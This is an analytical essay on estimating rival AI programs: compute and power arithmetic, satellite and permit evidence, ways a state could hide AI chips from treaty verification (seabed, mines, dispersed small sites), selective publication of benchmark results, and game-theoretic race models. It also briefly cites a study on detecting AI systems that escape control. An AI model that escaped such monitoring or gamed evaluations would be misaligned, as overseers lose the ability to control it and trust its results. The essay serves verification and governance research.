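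A mistake about the training method can matter as much as a mistake about the number of chips. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the figure of 10¹⁵. If the program trained in 8-bit format and kept its chips equally busy, every figure in the last column would double.

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the servers for the same 100,000 chips would draw up to about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads, which brings the peak for the whole site to between 180 and 210 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, or 100 megawatts. Analysts who agree on the number of chips can therefore publish power figures that differ by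 about a factor of two.

None of these figures measures how good the resulting model is. A training run that fails uses as much electricity as one that succeeds. The program may have divided its chips among dozens of experiments, or used most of them to answer customers' questions. Better algorithms and data let one developer get more from the same compute than another. Scher notes that researchers still have no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it. Having an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is like knowing the N1's size and fuel load, which did not show whether its engines would work.

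### Measuring buildings and power from satellites

Analysts start with satellite images of a site, preferably sharp enough to show details 30 centimeters across. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Analysts can also estimate power from the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, measures them, and looks up how much heat similar products can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity.

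Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, though in principle the method could be wrong by a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook the air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

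Repeated satellite pictures show whether a site is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began to clear the land. In March 2026, vapor rose from one building's cooling towers, while a second building had no vapor and still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans left colored streaks in the pictures, which happens when fans turn while the satellite records one color after another. Cars had also appeared outside, and Epoch concluded that the building was operating.

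Converting power into computing is harder because chips differ so much in efficiency. Epoch AI's pages on three sites (Horinger, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Google Omaha*) show how large the differences are. In the table below, IT power means the electricity that reaches the computing equipment.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China, 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | About 480 |
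| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China, 2026 | 221 | 123,000 | About 560 |
| Google Omaha, United States, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | About 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | About 2,290 |

An analyst who knew only that a site supplied 130 megawatts to its computers could use these ratios to estimate anywhere from 62,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Horinger figure is low partly because Huawei's chips are less efficient and partly because Epoch assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. That assumption is based on a reported occupancy rate for the area and cannot be checked with satellite images, which do not show the inside of a building.

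Satellite images seldom show who is using the chips, either. Epoch says ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses those at Bayin Ulanqab, and calls its identification of Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site speculative. Companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch also estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026 (range 30 to 79 percent).

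### Why power alone does not identify an AI site

A 130-megawatt load is large, but not rare enough to reveal a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. The true number was probably higher, because the estimate missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Most of these data centers stored files, ran websites or did other ordinary work. Similarly, Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers.

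Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to distinguish from AI sites by their electricity use, because both draw steady power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. The US government has identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Some factories and cold stores also run continuously.

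Suppose one of 1,000 large, steady electrical loads is a secret AI site, and analysts have a test that recognizes 95 percent of AI sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of other loads. The test would probably flag the secret site, along with about 50 innocent ones. Analysts would then need pictures, permits or informants to tell which one was the AI site.

### Orders, permits and jobs

Large projects produce public records. In the United States, a data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number of generators, the owner and the planned buildings. Chinese officials publish some records too. In September 2026 a local government announced that a third Horinger building had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch assumed that installing the servers would take three more months.

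Purchase records can reveal undisclosed discrepancies. Epoch's smuggling report cites news coverage of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of about 50,000 is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

Documents are better evidence of plans than of results, because companies delay, shrink or enlarge projects after filing for permits. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Developers' disclosures are also incomplete. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Some of the information it did find appeared only in Chinese-language announcements,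 which an analyst who reads only English would miss.

Hiring records can help because the field is small. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, so an intelligence agency could notice if many of them joined an obscure employer. A big data center also has to hire electricians and cooling technicians. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records. A state can also disguise its recruits, as China reportedly did with the former ASML engineers who worked under false names.

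### Informants and intercepted signals

People inside a project can reveal its purpose, its failures and its leaders' doubts, which photographs don't show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with an analysis of how to enforce it, argues that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would involve many people, any of whom might talk.

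Arithmetic gives the argument some support. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.2 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But the argument assumes that people decide independently and that someone believes them. More than 500 organizations worked on the N1, yet human sources told American analysts little about it. In 1961 a clandestine source correctly dismissed talk of "hundreds" of Soviet missiles, but American analysts put the remark in a footnote.

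*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a country is doing with its AI chips. Three depend on equipment in or around the chips, and the researchers expect that people could get around these until the technology improves. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could use these now, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

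Signals intelligence covers intercepted messages and data traffic. It might reveal an order for chips or a conversation between managers, but an operator can encrypt messages or keep computers off the internet. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site these methods could find. Important traffic can also be hard to pick out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape control, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag abnormal computer behavior automatically: "we never really succeeded at that."

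### Could a country hide a large AI project?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment stops looking unusual.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
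| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The threshold of 10,000 is based largely on one test of a program that sorts satellite images. In the test, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods.

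Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. According to the paper, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to build, but one with between 10,000 and 100,000 can't be ruled out. The paper also uses a count of the world's chips to set a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Of 20.2 million, researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner and could probably trace most of the rest, which leaves about a million unaccounted for.

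Even at a site near the lower end of that range, a country could train a powerful model without using any of its known data centers, though it would not match the newest models. By the formula above, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take a little over six months to perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch's speculative figure for training GPT-5.

An ordinary industrial building may be the best place to hide AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. Repairs would be easier in a mine, and easier still in an industrial building, where deliveries and staff go unnoticed. Such a building might be easier to find after completion than a seabed site, but its construction would attract much less attention.

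Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. They add that a country could spread one training run across several inconspicuous sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. It can't account for chips that disappeared before it started, and outsiders can't do it at all in a country that makes its own chips and refuses inspections.

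### Why algorithmic research is harder to see

A better algorithm can advance an AI program as much as a shipment of chips, but it isn't a physical object and needs no permit. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s fit in one server, use about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens, and could do that much computing in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such machine in the world.

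Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods help only at large scale. Researchers therefore eventually need many more chips to learn which ideas are worth using, which makes them easier to detect.

The people who do the research can also reveal a secret project. If AI systems take over most of that work, the project will need fewer experts who might talk, and Scher expects copies of an AI system to be much harder to find than human researchers. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to detect secret research, and secret data centers the hardest problem.

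### What three announced successes are worth

Suppose a program announces every success and hides every failure, and has announced three successes. Outsiders want to know whether it is strong or weak. In this illustration, a strong program succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts and a weak one in 30 percent.

If the program has made *n* attempts, the chance of exactly three successes is C(*n*, 3)*p*³(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻³, where *p* is its success rate and C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts from *n*. The chance for the strong program divided by the chance for the weak one measures how strongly the evidence favors one over the other.

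| Attempts | Chance of three successes if strong | Chance if weak | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 3% | Strong, by 19 to 1 |
| 4 | 41% | 8% | Strong, by about 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 13% | Strong, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 8% | 19% | Weak, by about 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 27% | Weak, by about 340 to 1 |

The announcements are the same in every row, but each additional hidden failure multiplies the odds in favor of the weak program by 3.5. An outsider who thinks four attempts and ten attempts equally likely should average the chances in those two rows, and the evidence then favors the strong program by only 1.2 to 1. Without some idea of the number of attempts, an outsider can learn almost nothing about reliability from three successes. Moscow announced three of its nine early Moon probes, a record that would favor the weak program by nearly 100 to 1.

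The calculation assumes that the success rate stays constant and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Real programs learn, so their early failures matter less for predicting their current success rate.

Silence can mislead people in the opposite direction. A weak program that makes four attempts has a 24 percent chance of failing every time and announcing nothing, so silence is only about 4 times as likely with no program as with a weak one. It is 625 times as likely with no program as with a strong one. Someone who assumed that any Soviet Moon program would be a good one could easily take the absence of announcements as proof that no program had ever existed.

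AI developers can select their benchmark results in a similar way. Suppose a model has an even chance of beating an equally good rival on any given test. If the developer names three tests in advance, the model has a 12.5 percent chance of winning all three. If the developer runs ten tests and publishes only three wins, the model has about a 95 percent chance of winning at least the three it needs. Even a weaker model, with a 30 percent chance on each test, would win at least three of the ten 62 percent of the time. Real tests overlap, so the exact figures would differ, but readers still need to know how many tests the developer ran.

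Repeated tries have the same effect within a single test. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries 97 percent of the time. The developer can then truthfully announce that the model solved the problem, but a customer who needs it to work on the first try will see it fail 70 percent of the time.

A selected result can still be good evidence of what a model can do. If the model solved a hard problem that wasn't in its training data, it has at least that much ability, just as Sputnik's weight gave a minimum for what Soviet rockets could lift.

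### A procedure for an assessment

DeepSeek's reported plan for a data center illustrates how to combine these methods. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg described a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg's information came from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek.

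1. Separate capacity, intent and achievement. The reports are evidence of intent. Finished buildings with running fans would be evidence of capacity. Only a model that outsiders could test would show what DeepSeek had achieved with the site. Readers of the 1957 missile estimate mistook capacity for intent.

2. Count attempts as well as successes. For the data center, this means finding out how many similar Chinese projects companies have announced and how many opened on time and at full size. For a model, it means asking how many tests the developer ran, and how many training runs came before the one it released.

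3. State a range and say what evidence would change it. If the site gets about as much computing from each megawatt as Epoch expects from the other two Inner Mongolian campuses, one gigawatt would support roughly 270,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. The range allows for uncertainty about whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, so if satellites showed no shells at Ulanqab by the end of 2026, an opening in early 2028 would look doubtful. A more efficient Huawei chip would raise the range.

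4. Record dissent, with the reasons for it. The US Army's dissent from the August 1960 missile estimate was useful because the estimate printed the reasoning along with the lower number. An analyst who thinks Ulanqab will open late, or that DeepSeek will rent most of its computing abroad, should likewise explain why and name the evidence that would settle the question.

5. Assess the chance of underestimating as well. The analysts should ask what they would expect to see if the program were twice as large as they think, and whether they have looked for it. DeepSeek could be renting chips in Malaysia, spreading its training over several small sites, or using an algorithm that needs half the compute. If their methods would miss all of these, finding no sign of them is no reason to lower the top of the range.

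## Whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's position

Better estimates of a rival's program can make a race safer or more dangerous. A government that learns it is far ahead may slow down and test more carefully, while one that learns its rival is close behind may skip tests to stay ahead. Economists and political scientists have used simple mathematical models to study whether rivals will reveal their positions and how doing so affects safety.

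### When silence counts as bad news

Two economics papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may report or conceal what he knows but can't lie about it, for example because the buyer can test the product.

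Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume an average quality of 50, and any seller above 50 would gain by disclosing their quality. The remaining silent sellers would all be below 50, so buyers would lower their guess to 25, and sellers between 25 and 50 would disclose too. This repeats until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism", and the sellers' best response is to disclose everything.

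Milgrom noted that this works only if buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers nevertheless withhold some news. One reason is that investors often don't know whether a silent manager has any news. They can't assume the worst about all silent managers, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none.

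Let *q* be the probability that a seller knows nothing about his product's quality. Informed sellers disclose quality above some threshold *t* and hide the rest. A seller at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *t* equals the average quality buyers expect from undisclosed products. If quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). When one seller in four is uninformed, informed sellers hide the worst third of their products. Even when only one in a hundred is uninformed, they can hide the worst 9 percent.

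*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and hides bad ones, so when he says nothing, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. AI developers can do the same with benchmarks, because a missing score may mean that the model did badly or that nobody ran the test.

### Why Soviet silence was hard to read

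Soviet silence always had a possible explanation other than failure, because officials kept nearly everything about rockets secret and often there had been no launch to report. If TASS had reported every successful launch and had no other reason to keep quiet, foreigners could have counted each unreported launch as a failure. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) also explains selective disclosure when releasing information can itself do damage. The location of a missile base is a military example.

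A government with hundreds of missiles has good reason to hide where they are, and a government with four may want to hide how few it has. The US Air Force could therefore treat missing evidence as a sign of a large hidden force. An investor in Dye's model would never do this, because a seller with an excellent product wants buyers to know about it.

The theory also assumes that nobody lies. This holds for Sputnik, because anyone with a suitable radio could check that it was in orbit, but not for Khrushchev's claim to be mass-producing missiles, which nobody abroad could check until satellites photographed the bases.

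Independent information can prompt a secretive organization to disclose more. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that when investors learn bad news for themselves, managers may release what they had withheld to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear. Soviet officials behaved somewhat similarly in December 1960, when two dog flights failed and they accounted only for the one that foreigners could track. Their account was incomplete, but without the foreign trackers they would probably have given none.

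### A race between two teams

Even if a rival would disclose everything, the information might make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

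How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity toward its rival, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Its rival wins, and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

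Suppose two teams have full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 percent, but its AI would be safe only 90 percent of the time, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.49. Neither team has a reason to reduce safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

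If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is *s* = *c*/2. When the rival follows this rule, a team wins with probability *c* − *s*, so its expected payoff, *s*(*c* − *s*), is highest at *s* = *c*/2. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3, for example, a safety level of 0.5 would let the weaker team win with one just under 0.2. If the stronger team chooses 0.3, the weaker team can only tie by taking no precautions at all, which would make winning worthless. The average risk is now 42 percent.

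The averages conceal large differences between pairs of teams.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

Knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk when the weaker team has less than half the capability of the stronger one, which is the case in half of all possible pairings. The average risk still rises because safety can't exceed 1, so a lead of 1.6 makes the winner no safer than a lead of 1, while a very small lead makes disaster almost certain.

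### When more information helps

The same formulas give different answers when the race changes.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, capability matters much more than cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2, so a reckless team can win only if its rival's capability is also below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens 19 percent of the time. In the last row, enmity is lower, and public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge. A team that knows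 it is behind still benefits if its rival succeeds safely, so it puts less pressure on the leader.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it is hardly an option now. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they didn't know how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Today's developers test their models constantly and publish many of the results.

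*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a team with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 wins only 52 percent of the time, so luck matters far more than the lead. If *m* is 10, it wins 73 percent of the time, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

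Whether public knowledge makes a race safer depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, two teams that know they are close will give up nearly all their precautions. When luck matters more, they gain little by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. In the main example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

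Some argue that races are less decisive in the early stages of research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought more effort would bring a bomb sooner.

Nobody can measure *m* for the current AI race. The leading Chinese models are perhaps four to eight months behind the American ones, and both sides can read the published test results. If armed forces take years to put a new model to use, a lead of a few months matters little, and this openness probably makes the race safer. But if AI speeds up its own development enough to turn a small lead into a large one quickly, the same test results could encourage both sides to neglect safety.

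In the extended model, greater enmity reduces safety whatever the teams know. Safety also falls if the loser's work can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each team then benefits less from its own caution. If one government minds a disaster less than the other, both become less careful, since the more cautious one takes fewer precautions to keep up.

### The models and the Soviet cases

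Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to illustrate the danger of private information. The United States wrongly believed it was behind and rushed to build missiles. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly showing how few missiles it had.

That is doubtful, because the buildup continued after American analysts corrected their estimate in 1961. The paper gives a similar example from the Second World War. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, observed that those working on the American bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race. A project started because of a false estimate can continue after officials correct the estimate, because by then many people have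 other reasons to want the project.

Much of the information in the space race was public on only one side. Soviet designers could read about Gemini and Apollo, while Americans saw Soviet successes and few of the failures. The paper treats the space race as a dangerous race between close rivals with public information, but neither model includes a race in which one side is open and the other closed. Voskhod 1 still fits the prediction about close rivals, since Soviet officials gave up pressure suits and ejection seats to fly a larger crew before Gemini flew.

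The N1 fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues less well, because its builders gained no speed by skipping a first-stage test stand. They lost rockets and a launch pad to faults that a stand might have revealed. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page raised a similar objection to the model, writing that AI developers may need some safety to make their systems work. Where this is true, information about a rival does less harm, because a team that wants to win has its own reasons to test.

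### Repeated races, bluffs and divided governments

Both models describe a single round, but real rivals meet again and can make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a continuing race in which the country that is behind can agree not to pursue one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such an agreement can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range. The rivals therefore need to know the gap, so information that would be harmful in a single round could make an agreement possible. Armstrong and colleagues likewise warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

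Whether disclosure is safe also depends on what the leader's rival would do while still behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, and that a capable and very hostile rival is more dangerous.

Neither race model allows bluffing, because anything a team learns about its rival is true, but their formulas can still show what a successful bluff would do. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and the other has 0.5 but convinces its rival that it has 2. With full enmity, a team that thinks it is behind takes almost no precautions. The deceived team wins because it is actually far ahead, and disaster is almost certain. If both teams had known the truth, the stronger one could have taken full precautions and still won, because its lead was 1. At half the enmity, the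 bluff would still raise the risk of disaster from zero to 50 percent. Correcting the false estimate would clearly be worthwhile in a race like this.

In the models, each government is also a single decision-maker. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within one government understand uncertainty differently. In 1960, for example, the US Air Force and Army drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of missile sites. Releasing accurate information may therefore strengthen one faction against another without changing what the government does.

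Governments may not know their own position either. In the models, teams that don't know their own capability are the most careful, but they still know exactly how safe their work is. The State Commission didn't know how safe the N1 was before its first launch. Its members had heard only an inflated estimate of the rocket's chances, and they went ahead with the launch.

Information about safety can reduce danger without revealing who is ahead. If one laboratory tells another about a fault in a method they both use, both can correct it. Learning that a rival is careless is less certain to reduce danger, because a team has less to lose by taking risks to overtake a careless rival. At an enmity of 0.5, losing has an expected value of 0.45 if the rival's safety level is 0.9, but only 0.1 if it is 0.2.

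### Capability and intention in the recent debate

Recent writers on AI races disagree that rivals are safer not knowing each other's position, partly because they worry about war as well as accidents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each believing that it had a good chance of winning. They also report that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and make such miscalculations rarer.

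More accurate information would not remove every reason for war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. If such a system would give its owner decisive military power, a government that saw its rival about to build one might attack first. Secrecy could remove this danger, but they think a project large enough to build one would probably be impossible to hide.

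Katzke and Futerman focus more on a rival's intentions than on its capabilities. In the two race models, every team is already racing, whereas Katzke and Futerman think governments would prefer that nobody raced and would join only if they expected others to. If so, a government that could verify its rival's restraint would have no reason to start. Their argument assumes that leaders understand the dangers, and a government confident that it could win safely might race anyway. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

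In 1963 Keldysh truthfully told Lovell that the Soviet Union had no plans for the time being to land a crew on the Moon. The Americans had no way to verify this, and a year later it was no longer true. Even a successful inspection in 1963 would have been out of date by then, so governments that rely on each other's restraint have to keep checking it.
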